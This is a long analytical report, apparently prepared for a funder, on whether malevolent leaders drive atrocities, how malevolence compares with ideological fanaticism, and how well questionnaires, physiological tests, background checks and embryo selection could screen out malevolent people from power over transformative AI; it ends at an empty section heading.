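Comparing a country before and after a ruler leaves doesn't reliably show the ruler's influence, because rulers usually fall as a result of something else, such as a lost war or an economic crisis, that would have changed the country anyway. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office. A heart attack has little to do with the economy, so if growth tends to shift after such deaths, the change of leader is probably the cause.

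Althaus and Baumann cite the study to support their claim that personality matters, at least in autocracies. A leader's personality probably matters less in democracies, where courts, legislatures and elections limit what a leader can do. The study's design suits the funder's question unusually well, because when a leader dies in office, the successor often comes from the same regime, as a replacement for a screened-out candidate would.

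Jones and Olken studied leaders' effect on economic growth since the Second World War, and a leader can ruin an economy without killing anyone. That effect could also come from a leader's competence, economic beliefs or quality of advisers. Even very strong evidence that leaders affect outcomes would not show that their malevolence is the cause.

There is less research on character itself. According to Althaus and Baumann, Gallagher and Allen (2014) found that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. This is closer to what the funder wants to know, but people who rate a past president's altruism probably know which wars he started, which could bias their ratings and produce the same pattern.

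Althaus and Baumann also argue that because psychopathy strongly predicts homicide, including calculated homicide, it would be odd if such traits played no part in killing on a large scale. That seems right, but it does little to show how large a part they play. A murderer can act alone, whereas a genocide needs many thousands of participants, and there are too few psychopaths to make up most of them.

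### Ideological fanaticism

Ideology is the most serious rival to malevolence as an explanation of atrocities. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines ideological fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. Its main examples are Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism. Followers of such movements are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, and some commit horrific acts out of sincere moral conviction. If an otherwise ordinary believer had led the Nazi party instead of Hitler, he would still have believed that certain groups had to be destroyed.

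According to the essay, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The exceptions are Leopold's Congo and the First World War, which it attributes mainly to competition between states. About 253 million people died in all episodes of mass violence since 1800 with more than 500,000 deaths. The essay attributes 69 per cent of those deaths to fanatical actors and 16 per cent to clearly non-fanatical ones.

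These figures depend on several debatable decisions. The essay splits the Second World War into three atrocities and classifies all three as fanatical. Starting in 1800 leaves out the Mongol conquests and most of the Atlantic slave trade, which were driven more by the desire for conquest and profit than by fanaticism. An ideology can also accompany a conflict that was caused by something else, such as Chinese rebels' real grievances against their rulers or Germans' resentment of the settlement after the First World War. The essay concedes that many of its classifications are uncertain, and claims only that fanaticism was one of the few most important causes in each of the eight cases.

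The count also leaves out unintended deaths, such as the roughly 30 million in the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which the essay attributes to delusional theories about farming. It excludes them on the grounds that technology is steadily reducing accidental deaths, so what powerful people want will matter increasingly. This is a reasonable way to study the far future, but it complicates the case against malevolent leaders, because Althaus and Baumann list the Great Leap Forward among the atrocities in which such leaders were directly involved. If delusion caused the famine, a kind ruler with the same theories might have started it too, although he would probably have stopped sooner once he heard that people were starving.

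A more basic weakness of the count, for the funder, is that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were both fanatical and malevolent, so their atrocities are evidence for either explanation. The count doesn't look at fanatical movements led by kind people or at cruel leaders who had no ideology, which would be needed to separate the two.

### Punishment without end

Most people who want wrongdoers to suffer have only a few wrongdoers in mind and want the punishment to end. The wish is more dangerous in a fanatic, who may regard everyone who disagrees with him as evil and believe that no punishment is too long.

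*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia about eternal punishment. One item said that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". It counted respondents as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with this, answered "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. Between 11 and 14 per cent met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, as did between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

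The essay gives good reasons to doubt these numbers. The researchers threw out almost two thirds of the sample for failing checks on attention, honesty or consistency, which left 1,084 people. In Pakistan only 13 per cent of respondents passed. Of those, 51 per cent agreed that we should create hell, but only about 11 per cent also gave matching answers to the other two questions. The samples came from online panels and did not represent the six populations. Someone who hurries through a paid survey may also read the question as asking only whether evil people are bad.

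Agreeing with a survey statement is also very different from building a torture chamber. Most religious believers would regard a man-made hell as blasphemy, and according to the essay, no serious theologian is known to have proposed one. The essay replies that powerful AI might reduce the difference between saying and doing, because a person could get what he wanted by answering a question about it. That is a fair point about whoever controls such an AI, but it doesn't make the survey a good guide to how that person would answer.

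Even a perfect test for sadism would miss many of the people who say they want endless punishment. Wanting to create hell correlated fairly weakly with sadism (0.25), so differences in sadism account for only about 6 per cent (0.25 squared) of the variation in how people's answers rank. Its correlations with several items about fanaticism were also fairly weak, at 0.26 to 0.37.

### Whether fanatics would change their minds

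Some writers on AI hope that a powerful system could serve what its user would want after learning more and thinking carefully, rather than what he wants now. A cruel wish based on a mistake might then disappear. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* doubts that this would work on fanatics, because they seem to want, most deeply, confirmation that they were right. For a religious fanatic, becoming the person he wishes he were might mean becoming more devout. The essay imagines a theocratic ruler in 2040 who has had thousands of people tortured and executed. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities, and he might well prefer an AI that reshaped the world to fit his beliefs.

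Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, once suggested that terrorists would need great humility to build an aligned superintelligence, and might therefore realise that they should aim it at something better than their own commandments. The essay argues that they could steal the technology without acquiring the humility. It concedes that some fanatics might agree to an unbiased process of learning if they were sure it would vindicate them, and that many fanatics are capable of reform. Nobody has tested what fanatics would want after reflecting with the help of an advanced AI, so the claim that their wishes would stay the same is an informed guess.

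Malevolent people may be easier to change than fanatics. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an earlier note, points out that some people with strong dark traits dislike their urges and would get rid of them if they could. Others endorse their urges and see empathy as weakness, and the note leaves open how many belong to each group. The later essay adds that malevolent people mostly want things for themselves, so it would be easier to bargain with them, whereas a fanatic may regard any bargain as betrayal. If this is right, a fanatic in control of advanced AI would be more likely than a psychopath to insist on suffering he would never see.

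But fanatics are in a weak position to gain that control. The essay counts only three authoritarian states, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, as clearly under fanatical rule, and together they have about 0.5 per cent of world GDP. A malevolent person does not need to take over a country first, since he could already be working at a leading AI company.

### Malevolent people in fanatical movements

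Even if fanaticism is the larger danger, removing malevolent people might make it less deadly. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says that the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strong dark traits. Althaus and Baumann cite studies in which people with such traits were more likely to say they would take part in political violence, to hold extreme political views and to support neo-Nazis or the Ku Klux Klan. They think the traits mostly lead to the beliefs, rather than the reverse, because personality is harder to change than opinion.

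Dark traits plausibly attract people to extremism, but the studies show correlations, and years of obedience to a cruel doctrine may also make a person crueller. Even if the traits do attract people, knowing this doesn't help much if a movement can find enough ordinary recruits who lack them.

The more important claim is that malevolent leaders make ideologies worse. Most doctrines leave room for interpretation, and Stalin, Mao and Kim Il-sung each created his own version of Marxism. Althaus and Baumann point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. This comparison in effect applies Jones and Olken's method to atrocities, because Stalin ruled until he died. After his death in 1953, the party and its doctrine remained in place, but the mass executions did not resume and his successors released large numbers of prisoners. Similarly, the Cultural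 Revolution ended when Mao died in office in 1976.

These changes have other explanations. Stalin had already destroyed most of the people he regarded as enemies, and the officials who survived him had good reason to end a system in which they might be next. Khrushchev had helped carry out the purges in the 1930s. His career shows how much the same man's conduct can depend on who is above him, which is evidence that both incentives and the person who sets them matter.

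North Korea is a weak counterexample. Its prison camps outlasted both Kim Il-sung and his son Kim Jong-il, but Althaus and Baumann count the son as malevolent too, so the country did not get an ordinary ruler when the father died. A handful of successions can't settle how much of an atrocity is due to one man, but they make it hard to believe that the Soviet and Chinese systems would have killed as many people no matter who was in charge.

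Advanced AI could make a ruler's character matter more than it has in the past. Stalin needed police, guards and informers, any of whom could be frightened, bribed or replaced by someone with a conscience. A ruler whose AI systems did this work would depend much less on other people and have less reason to terrorise potential rivals, so his actions would depend more on what he wanted. This strengthens the case for keeping sadists from such power, but it equally strengthens the case for keeping fanatics from it, and even an ordinary person might become dangerous after centuries of being answerable to nobody.

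## Whether malevolent people can be identified and screened out

Screening for malevolence is much harder than studying dark traits in volunteers, who usually answer anonymously and gain nothing by lying. Malevolent candidates for prime minister, or for the top job at an AI company, would try hard to look harmless because they would have so much to gain.

### Questionnaires

On most questionnaires about dark traits, people rate how well statements describe them. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* (Buckels, Williams and colleagues, 2023) measured students' sadism with statements such as "I enjoy mocking losers to their face". Anyone applying for a job can see that they should disagree with this statement, even if it is true of them.

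Many applicants cheat on questions much milder than those about malevolence. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* cites an estimate that 32 per cent of American job applicants exaggerate their good qualities. Employers could still compare scores if everybody exaggerated by the same amount, but some people exaggerate much more than others. According to *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, this changes how candidates rank and distorts what the scores measure.

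The evidence on how much faking matters is mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* reports that faking makes scores less reliable and worse at predicting outcomes such as job performance. But Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The "g" in Faking*, cite a meta-analytic finding that questionnaires predict just as well when applicants fake, which they interpret as a sign that faking well requires intelligence. Employers may not mind this, because applicants clever enough to work out the ideal answers will probably be good at the job too. But it is a problem for screening out malevolent people, because the best fakers would include the intelligent, self-controlled people whom Althaus and Baumann fear most.

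Psychologists have tried to make questionnaires harder to fake. A forced-choice questionnaire makes people choose between statements that sound about equally good or equally bad, so they can't claim every virtue. This may help with a trait like sociability, but it is hard to write a statement that reveals that someone enjoys cruelty and sounds no worse than the alternative. Other tests have people perform a task without knowing which trait it measures. Althaus and Baumann think the few such tests that exist have low validity, though they describe their reading of that literature as cursory.

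Even honest answers may be a poor guide to what someone will do with power. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), a meta-analysis of research on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, found that these traits generally correlate with bad outcomes. But most of the research relies on self-reports collected at a single point in time. The paper calls the usual measures too simple to capture the malevolent sides of personality, and recommends also asking other people about the participants and following the participants over time.

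### Colleagues, background checks and covert tests

Employers can ask colleagues about a candidate instead of relying on the candidate's own answers, which may be lies. In a 360-degree review, superiors, peers and subordinates rate the same person, usually anonymously. A malevolent person may have charmed some of them, and could bribe or threaten others. The results also depend on whom the employer asks, since some corporate psychopaths impress their superiors but are rated badly by their subordinates.

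Clare Diane Harris, a researcher who has argued for developing better tests of malevolence, thinks reviews work best on people who don't yet have much power. Callous people often fall out with those around them and keep having to move on, so former colleagues may be able to warn a new employer. Once someone runs an organisation, his staff may fear that he will work out who criticised him. Narcissists also tend to divide opinion, and praise from devoted followers may outweigh a few damning reports.

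Experienced politicians have misjudged dictators whom they met in person. Althaus and Baumann recall that Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and that Churchill thought Chamberlain had been wrong but believed he was right to trust Stalin. Truman expected Stalin to keep his agreements. The three leaders may have said some of this for diplomatic reasons, and none of them had worked under the man he was judging. But voters and company boards usually know a candidate no better than these leaders knew the dictators.

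Background checks cover what a person has done. For a top-secret clearance, American investigators review medical and psychiatric records, interview people who know the applicant, and sometimes add a lie-detector test. A history of fraud or intimidation is harder to hide from them than on a questionnaire. Investigators can still miss warning signs, as some critics say they did when they cleared Edward Snowden, who later leaked American intelligence files. The checks are also mainly for traits other than malevolence. New Zealand's rules, for instance, require integrity, defined as honesty, trustworthiness and loyalty, so a loyal sadist with no criminal record might well pass.

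Some police forces test their officers in secret. For example, an investigator might hand in a wallet full of cash to see whether the officer records all of it. The officer can't tell the test from ordinary work, so he can't behave well only when he is being tested. But a strategic person could behave well whenever anyone might be watching, and would seem harmless until he had enough power to stop worrying about tests. Staging believable situations also takes a lot of staff and money, and an officer's honesty about a wallet is weak evidence of whether he would enjoy torture.

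Nobody seems to have measured how often reviews, background checks or covert tests catch malevolent candidates for powerful posts. Background checks are probably the best of these methods, because they can uncover serious harm a person has already done.

### Physiological tests

Physiological tests measure reactions that people don't fully control. In a startle test, electrodes near the eye record how strongly a person blinks at a sudden noise. Most people blink harder while looking at disturbing pictures than at pleasant or neutral ones. People with psychopathic traits tend to show a smaller increase, apparently because the pictures disturb them less. Pupil tests similarly record how much people's pupils widen when they see something upsetting.

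Other tests measure the brain more directly. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through the scalp, millisecond by millisecond. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow to show which parts of the brain are active. Althaus and Baumann hope that such methods could detect signs of pleasure, or an absence of distress, when someone sees a person or an animal in pain.

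The differences researchers have found so far are small. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues, 2019) pooled 12 studies of 1,112 male offenders. The studies measured startle, sweating, heart rate or EEG responses to threats such as loud noises and unpleasant pictures. Men with more callous and manipulative traits reacted less, but the correlation was only −0.22, so the traits accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in reactions. Impulsive and antisocial behaviour (−0.005) and the total psychopathy score (−0.05) had almost no correlation with the reactions.

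The evidence for brain scans and pupil tests is weaker. Kozhuharova and colleagues searched separately for brain-imaging studies that met their criteria and found none to add. Althaus and Baumann warn that neuroscience studies often have too few participants to give reproducible results. Researchers have measured pupil reactions in small children and violent prisoners, groups that differ greatly from candidates for high office.

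Buckels and colleagues ran startle tests on ordinary students. In their first experiment, 160 students startled no more at unpleasant pictures than at pleasant ones, so the researchers could not tell whom the pictures disturbed. In the second, they showed 244 students sequences of pictures that grew steadily more disturbing, and startle increased. The increase was smaller in students with higher overall psychopathy scores (correlations between −0.18 and −0.20). Two of the three sadism scales gave similar results (−0.17 and −0.21), but the third showed almost no link.

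These correlations may also be higher than a real screening programme would find. About two fifths of the students came from the most and least sadistic fifths of a larger group, and including many extreme scorers usually inflates a correlation. Machiavellianism and narcissism had no significant link with the increase in startle, so someone who is manipulative and narcissistic but not sadistic might react like anyone else.

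Weak reactions can also be a sign of boldness. In *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task*, researchers measured how much 1,082 children aged nine or ten sweated before and during a loud noise. Parents rated children with weaker reactions as bolder, both then and five years later, but not as meaner. The children's own ratings, however, did link weaker reactions to meanness. A test based on such reactions might reject calm people who would do well in a crisis.

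Not every experiment finds the expected deficit. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* compared how quickly 64 offenders, 21 of them diagnosed psychopaths, responded to fearful and neutral faces. Psychopathy had no detectable effect specific to fearful faces, though reaction times may miss differences that a startle test would detect.

People can also cheat on some physiological tests. Harris considers heart rate and sweating unpromising partly because people can change them, for instance by breathing fast. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of the lie detectors that US agencies use, warned that people can deliberately alter every reaction a polygraph records, and that serious spies would have the motive and resources to learn how. Startle and pupil reactions are probably harder to control, but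 a candidate for high office could practise for months, though it is unclear how much that would help.

### What prisoners can't reveal

Many of these studies used people whom courts or doctors had already identified. Psychopaths in prison are usually there because they were violent, reckless or careless. Althaus and Baumann worry most about self-controlled malevolent people, who take care to appear kind and have no reason to see a therapist. They note that many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries.

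A test developed on prisoners might identify the wrong people. According to Kozhuharova and colleagues, psychopathic offenders score high on both callousness and impulsive, antisocial behaviour, whereas people outside prison who have such traits mostly show the emotional deficits, in a milder form. A computer program trained to distinguish the brain scans of imprisoned psychopaths from those of other people might therefore detect impulsiveness, or the effects of drug use and long imprisonment, and so miss a sadist who is calm and patient.

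Startle tests may suffer less from this problem, because weak reactions among the offenders were associated with callousness but not with impulsiveness. But among students, those with impulsive tendencies also showed a slightly smaller increase in startle. Buckels and colleagues counted students as sadistic if they admitted to it on a questionnaire, which a strategic person would not do if anything depended on the result.

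To find out whether a test works on people who strategically hide their malevolence, researchers would need a group known to be malevolent despite having hidden it successfully, and nobody has such a group. The best substitute might be to test thousands of people early in their careers and see who later abuses power, but that could take decades.

### Whether better tests are within reach

In 2024 Harris and the psychologist William McAuliffe disagreed about whether better tests are worth pursuing. McAuliffe had written his doctorate on how to measure kind and unkind traits when people are trying to make a good impression. He first thought that better behavioural experiments and analysis of people's writing could help considerably, but he became much more pessimistic, and one of his own attempts at a better measure failed.

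His main objection is that tests which are harder to fake also tend to be much noisier, so a questionnaire that people can fake may still predict an individual's behaviour better than a test they can't. Getting more information from hard-to-fake tests might require very invasive methods, such as collecting, without permission, everything a person has written online.

Harris agrees that questionnaires are useless or worse for screening, though she thinks they have a place in anonymous research. She would prefer to combine several physiological tests whose errors are unrelated, much as doctors learn more about epilepsy from EEG and fMRI together than from either alone. She admits that many of the known effects are quite small and that no single test would be much use. But she argues that researchers have given little attention to using such tests for screening, and that slow, expensive tests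 would be acceptable because they would be needed only for a few powerful posts.

The National Research Council reached a similar view about lie detection. It saw good theoretical reasons to expect that combining methods would help, but found no serious investigation of whether it did.

A rough calculation shows how much improvement Harris's plan would need. Suppose malevolence and test scores both follow a bell curve, the aim is to catch the most malevolent 1 per cent of candidates, and the test rejects the 10 per cent with the most suspicious scores. A test with a correlation of 0.22, as in the meta-analysis of offenders, would catch about 24 per cent of the most malevolent group. Five such tests with unrelated errors would together catch about 46 per cent, and catching 80 per cent would take about 20 tests.

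In practice the tests' errors would overlap, because a candidate who is exhausted or taking medication may react oddly on every test. But extremely malevolent people might differ from everybody else more sharply than a bell curve implies, which would make them easier to catch. Giving several tests to the same people would show how much the errors overlap, and a funder could probably pay for this study without committing to a screening programme. Until someone runs it, McAuliffe's pessimism fits the evidence better, though the evidence doesn't rule out Harris's approach.

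### How many harmless people a good test would flag

Suppose someone nevertheless develops a good test, which flags 80 per cent of malevolent people (its sensitivity) and passes 90 per cent of harmless people (its specificity). If 1 per cent of 10,000 candidates are malevolent, the test flags 80 of the 100 malevolent candidates and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of the 1,070 people flagged are malevolent, which gives the test a positive predictive value of about 7.5 per cent.

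The result depends heavily on how common malevolence is. If 10 per cent of the candidates are malevolent, the same test flags 800 malevolent and 900 harmless people, so about 47 per cent of those flagged are malevolent. Sanz-García and colleagues found roughly this rate of psychopathy among managers and certain other professionals, and roughly the earlier rate in the general population on the stricter measure. But people who would enjoy torturing others are presumably much rarer than people who meet the criteria for psychopathy.

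The National Research Council considered a case where dangerous people are even rarer, with 10 spies among 10,000 government employees taking polygraph tests. It assumed that the polygraph was more accurate than the evidence justified. A setting sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. A setting that flagged fewer people would fail only 39 loyal employees but let 8 of the spies pass.

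| Example | Dangerous people per 10,000 | People flagged | Dangerous people among them | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, 1% malevolent | 100 | 1,070 | 80 | 7.5% |
| Good test, 10% malevolent | 1,000 | 1,700 | 800 | 47% |
| Skilled deceivers, 1% malevolent | 100 | 1,010 | 20 | 2% |
| Polygraph for spies, sensitive setting | 10 | 1,606 | 8 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph for spies, strict setting | 10 | 41 | 2 | 5% |

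In the example with skilled deceivers, malevolent people have learned to beat the test, so it flags only 20 per cent of them. It still flags 10 per cent of harmless people, who have not practised. About 98 per cent of the people it flags are therefore harmless.

### When rejecting harmless candidates is acceptable

A test can be worth using even if most of the people it flags are harmless. If 1 per cent of 10,000 candidates are malevolent, an employer who rejects everyone the good test flags is left with 8,930 people, of whom 20 are malevolent. The chance that a randomly chosen candidate is malevolent falls from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, but the employer turns away about 12 harmless people for every malevolent one.

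That trade-off is reasonable if a malevolent person in the post would do more than about 12 times as much damage as the loss of a harmless candidate. Posts that control nuclear weapons or transformative AI easily meet this condition, especially if several other people could do the job equally well. A middle manager's post probably doesn't meet it, and the post of a scientist whom nobody can replace may not either.

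The benefit nearly disappears, however, if malevolent people can beat the test. In the example with skilled deceivers, 80 of the 8,990 people who pass are malevolent. That is 0.9 per cent, compared with 1 per cent without any test, and the employer has turned away 990 harmless people. If the test flagged fewer than 10 per cent of malevolent people, they would pass more often than harmless people, and screening would increase the share of candidates who are malevolent. For the most powerful posts, it therefore matters much more whether strategic people can beat the test than how many harmless people it flags.

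A second test could clear some of the people whom the first wrongly flagged. The National Research Council points out that doctors who screen for rare diseases usually have either a far more accurate first test or a better one to follow it up, and that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. It advised agencies that use polygraph screening at all to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. A thorough background check could be the follow-up test for malevolence, though it would cost a lot to investigate a thousand people to find 80 malevolent ones. Agencies that can't afford this may have to stall or end the careers of many loyal employees.

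Screening mistakes may also fall more heavily on some groups than others. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react to a polygraph test much as liars do. It also warns that too much faith in a test can lead an organisation to relax its other precautions. A malevolent person who had passed a test might be harder to remove than one who had never taken it.

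Screening for malevolence might help simply because people believe the test works. The National Research Council thinks polygraph screening probably deters some bad applicants and leads some people to confess for this reason. However, the most confident manipulators would be the least likely to stay away.

### Who would agree to take the test

Screening is least likely to reach the people who already have the most power. Nobody could have made Stalin take a test for malevolence once he controlled the police. A founder who holds most of the votes in his company can refuse one too, and a party leader often has a large say in how the party chooses candidates, and so in whether it screens them. Even in a democracy, a compulsory test for the head of government could be hard to introduce. American presidents need no security clearance, and adding a personality test to the qualifications in the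 Constitution would probably require an amendment.

Organisations may not want to test for malevolence. Althaus and Baumann suggest that psychopathic or narcissistic leaders can be useful to a company or party because they negotiate hard or win over the public. Some voters may even want a somewhat malevolent leader, as long as the leader seems to be on their side. Most people probably also overestimate their ability to spot such traits without a test.

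Valuable employees can resist screening as well. In 1999 the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear-weapons laboratories, planned to give polygraph tests to 3,000 employees. The department cut the number to 800 after some laboratory staff objected, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). Leading AI researchers would have similar bargaining power, since a company that insisted on scanning their brains might lose them to a rival that didn't.

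But organisations have often adopted intrusive tests, including inaccurate ones. At least 5,000 American companies were using written honesty tests in 1984, and employers gave about 1.7 million polygraph tests to workers and applicants in 1985. The US government was slow to give up the polygraph even after the National Research Council judged it too inaccurate for employee screening. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed expanding the department's programme as an option for Congress, along with narrowing or ending it.

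Althaus and Baumann see more hope in candidates who want to prove they are trustworthy. If a few respected politicians took an accurate test and published the results, refusing to take it might start to look suspicious, as refusing to release tax returns can. They add that screening could be valuable even if only a few companies or government departments used it. This seems right for appointments that somebody else controls, such as when a board chooses a new chief executive or a laboratory chooses which staff can access its most powerful AI models. Screening would do little about a dictator or a founder who is already in charge.

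Testing people before they become powerful would avoid some of these difficulties, since a junior official can't easily refuse a test. But nobody knows which junior officials will be powerful in thirty years, so the programme would have to test a very large number. It would flag many harmless people at the start of their careers, and whoever ran it could abuse their power over future politicians.

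### What the law allows

In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving lie-detector tests to applicants or employees. It covers devices used to judge whether someone is honest, so it is unclear whether it would apply to a startle test for callousness. It does not cover written honesty tests, and it exempts government employers, which is why the Department of Energy could keep using the polygraph.

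The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 is probably a bigger obstacle. It forbids employers to give applicants a medical examination before offering them a job. After making an offer, employers may require an examination if they require it of everyone entering the same kind of job, but they can't withdraw the offer because of a disability unless the reason is job-related and necessary for the business. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that a personality questionnaire a company had used to decide promotions was a medical examination, because it could reveal mental illness. The questionnaire includes a scale called "psychopathic deviate". A brain scan or clinical interview for psychopathy would very likely count as a medical examination too.

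An employer could still argue that a test is necessary for a post with enormous responsibility, but it would have to show that the test predicts dangerous behaviour in that post. That would be hard with correlations of about 0.2 from studies of students and prisoners. Background checks face fewer of these legal problems because they concern conduct.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under European Commission guidelines, the ban also covers job applicants. A system that inferred pleasure from a candidate's pupils or brain activity while he watched someone suffer would probably break this rule, unless the safety exception applied. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so an intelligence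 agency might be free to use a test that an AI company in the same country could not.

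## Whether selecting embryos or emulated minds would work in time

Choosing among embryos would avoid many of the problems of testing adults, who can lie on a questionnaire or refuse to take one. Choosing whose brain to copy into a computer would also avoid them, to a lesser extent. But genetic prediction of personality is weak, nobody can yet copy a human brain, and both methods could come too late to affect who controls transformative AI.

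### The embryo proposal

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually gives a couple several embryos to choose from. Laboratories can read an embryo's DNA and calculate polygenic scores before doctors transfer it to the womb. Althaus and Baumann suggest rejecting embryos whose scores for Dark Tetrad traits lie above, say, the 99th percentile. They don't advocate genetic enhancement, and their rule would barely change the average personality because it rejects only embryos with extremely high scores.

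They expect genes to offer unusual leverage over personality because upbringing seems to offer so little. By their figures, genetic differences account for about 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in adult personality, and the environment siblings share for only about 5 to 25 per cent. Most of the rest comes from measurement error and chance events that nobody knows how to influence.

### Why a heritable trait can be hard to predict

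Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers can estimate it by comparing relatives, without knowing which genes are involved. Building a polygenic score is much harder because they have to find the relevant genetic variants and estimate the effect of each.

In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare the DNA of many people at millions of points and record which variants are more common in people with more of a trait. For antisocial behaviour, Tielbeek, Uffelmann and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Genetic Architecture of Broad Antisocial Behavior*, pooled 28 samples with 85,359 people. Family studies estimate the heritability of such behaviour at about 50 per cent, but the common variants in this study together accounted for only 8.4 per cent of the variation. A score built from them explained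 1.0 per cent of the variation in symptoms of conduct disorder, a childhood diagnosis, among 4,201 young Americans.

The first drop, from 50 to 8.4 per cent, probably has several causes. The lower figure leaves out rare variants and variants that matter only in combination with others, and family studies may overstate heritability. The second drop occurs mostly because thousands of variants each have a tiny effect, and even 85,359 people are too few to measure those effects precisely.

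The score predicted outcomes better in some groups than in others. It was significantly associated with 12 of the 22 outcomes that Tielbeek and colleagues tested, including criminal convictions. It explained 3.9 per cent of the variation in teachers' ratings in a Canadian study of only 341 children, but had no significant association with antisocial behaviour in another Canadian sample.

Antisocial behaviour is also a poor stand-in for malevolence. In *The Genetic Architecture of Self-Reported Psychopathy in Adults*, Tubbs, Mallard and colleagues (2026) carried out the first large genome-wide study of psychopathy itself, with up to 10,558 people. Common variants accounted for 12 to 14 per cent of its variation, more than for antisocial behaviour, but no single variant reached the usual significance threshold. The genetic correlation between psychopathy and antisocial behaviour was only 0.54.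 A score designed to predict rule-breaking would therefore be even worse at predicting callousness.

The most successful score in this area shows the same problem. It combines data from 1.5 million people on seven traits, such as smoking, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and number of sexual partners. Tanksley, Brislin and colleagues (2024) report in *Do Polygenic Indices Capture "Direct" Effects on Child Externalizing Behavior Problems?* that it explains 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in a general tendency towards behaviour of this kind. But that figure comes from comparing people from different families, who also grow up in different homes. When Tanksley and colleagues used twins and parent–child trios to isolate the effect of the child's own genes, the standardised effect on behaviour problems was 0.13 to 0.19, which corresponds to roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the variation.

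That score mainly reflects poor self-control, so a patient, calculating sadist might well have a low one.

### What a score could achieve

The effect of selection depends on r, the correlation between the score and the trait. This correlation is the square root of the share of the trait's variation that the score explains, so a score that explains 1 per cent has r = 0.1.

If parents choose the embryo with the lowest score out of n, the child's trait is lowered on average by r × i / √2 standard deviations. Here r is the correlation between the score and the trait, and i is how many standard deviations below the mean the lowest of n random draws from a bell curve falls on average. Dividing by √2 allows for scores varying less among siblings than among strangers. With r = 0.1 and five embryos, i is 1.16 and the reduction is 0.1 × 1.16 / 1.41, or about 0.08 standard deviations. For men's height,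 that would be about half a centimetre.

The 99th-percentile rule, by contrast, leaves most embryos alone. Let T be the trait and S the score, both measured in standard deviations from the mean, with S = r × T + noise. About one person in 740 has a T above 3. These people average 3.28 on the trait, so with r = 0.1 they average only 0.33 on the score. Only about 2 per cent of them exceed the cutoff of 2.33, so the rule would miss the other 98 per cent even if every parent in the world followed it. The net reduction in such people would be nearer 1 per cent, because parents would have a different child instead, and a few of those children would also have a T above 3.

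| Variation the score explains | Shift from choosing the lowest of five | Extreme people the rule would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (conduct disorder, American sample) | 0.08 standard deviations | 2% |
| 3.9% (best result for antisocial behaviour) | 0.16 | 4% |
| 13% (all common variants for psychopathy) | 0.30 | 11% |
| 50% (everything heritable, if effects simply add up) | 0.58 | 50% |

These calculations assume that traits and scores follow bell curves, that parents don't resemble each other on the trait, that the score works as well within families as between them, that all five embryos could become healthy babies, and that parents care about nothing else. The last three assumptions make the method look more effective than it would be. *PEStimate*, a tool for predicting the results of embryo screening for disease, showed that earlier estimates of the benefit were too high because they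 ignored embryos that fail to implant. According to *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, scores work less well among family members than in the general population, and nobody has fully tested them in embryos. The paper advises against routinely using scores on their own to choose embryos.

Few parents would select embryos, at least at first. Althaus and Baumann report that IVF accounts for 2 to 8 per cent of births in several Western countries. If IVF accounted for 5 per cent of births and every couple using it followed the rule, a score that explained 1 per cent of the variation would exclude about one in 900 of the country's most extreme people.

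Althaus and Baumann reply that if genetic technology produces people of extraordinary intelligence, those people will probably hold a large share of powerful posts, and their parents or makers will already be selecting embryos. Screening this small group could therefore matter far more than its share of births suggests, even if few other parents take part. But the score is no more accurate for this group than for anyone else.

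Scores will improve as samples grow. A standard approximation in genetics puts the share of variation a score explains at h² / (1 + M / (N × h²)), where h² is the share due to common variants, N is the number of people studied and M is the number of effectively independent stretches of DNA, usually assumed to be about 60,000. For Tielbeek and colleagues' sample, the formula gives 0.9 per cent, close to what they found. For the psychopathy study, it gives about 0.3 per cent. Reaching half the 13 per cent ceiling would require a sample of about 460,000 people.

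Samples of that size exist for ordinary personality traits. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* used between 237,390 and 682,688 people per trait and found 208 independent locations in the genome linked with neuroticism, but only three linked with agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness. A larger psychopathy study would also need hundreds of thousands of people to admit to callousness on a questionnaire, and some of the variants it found might be linked with willingness to admit callousness rather than with callousness itself.

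### Children born too late

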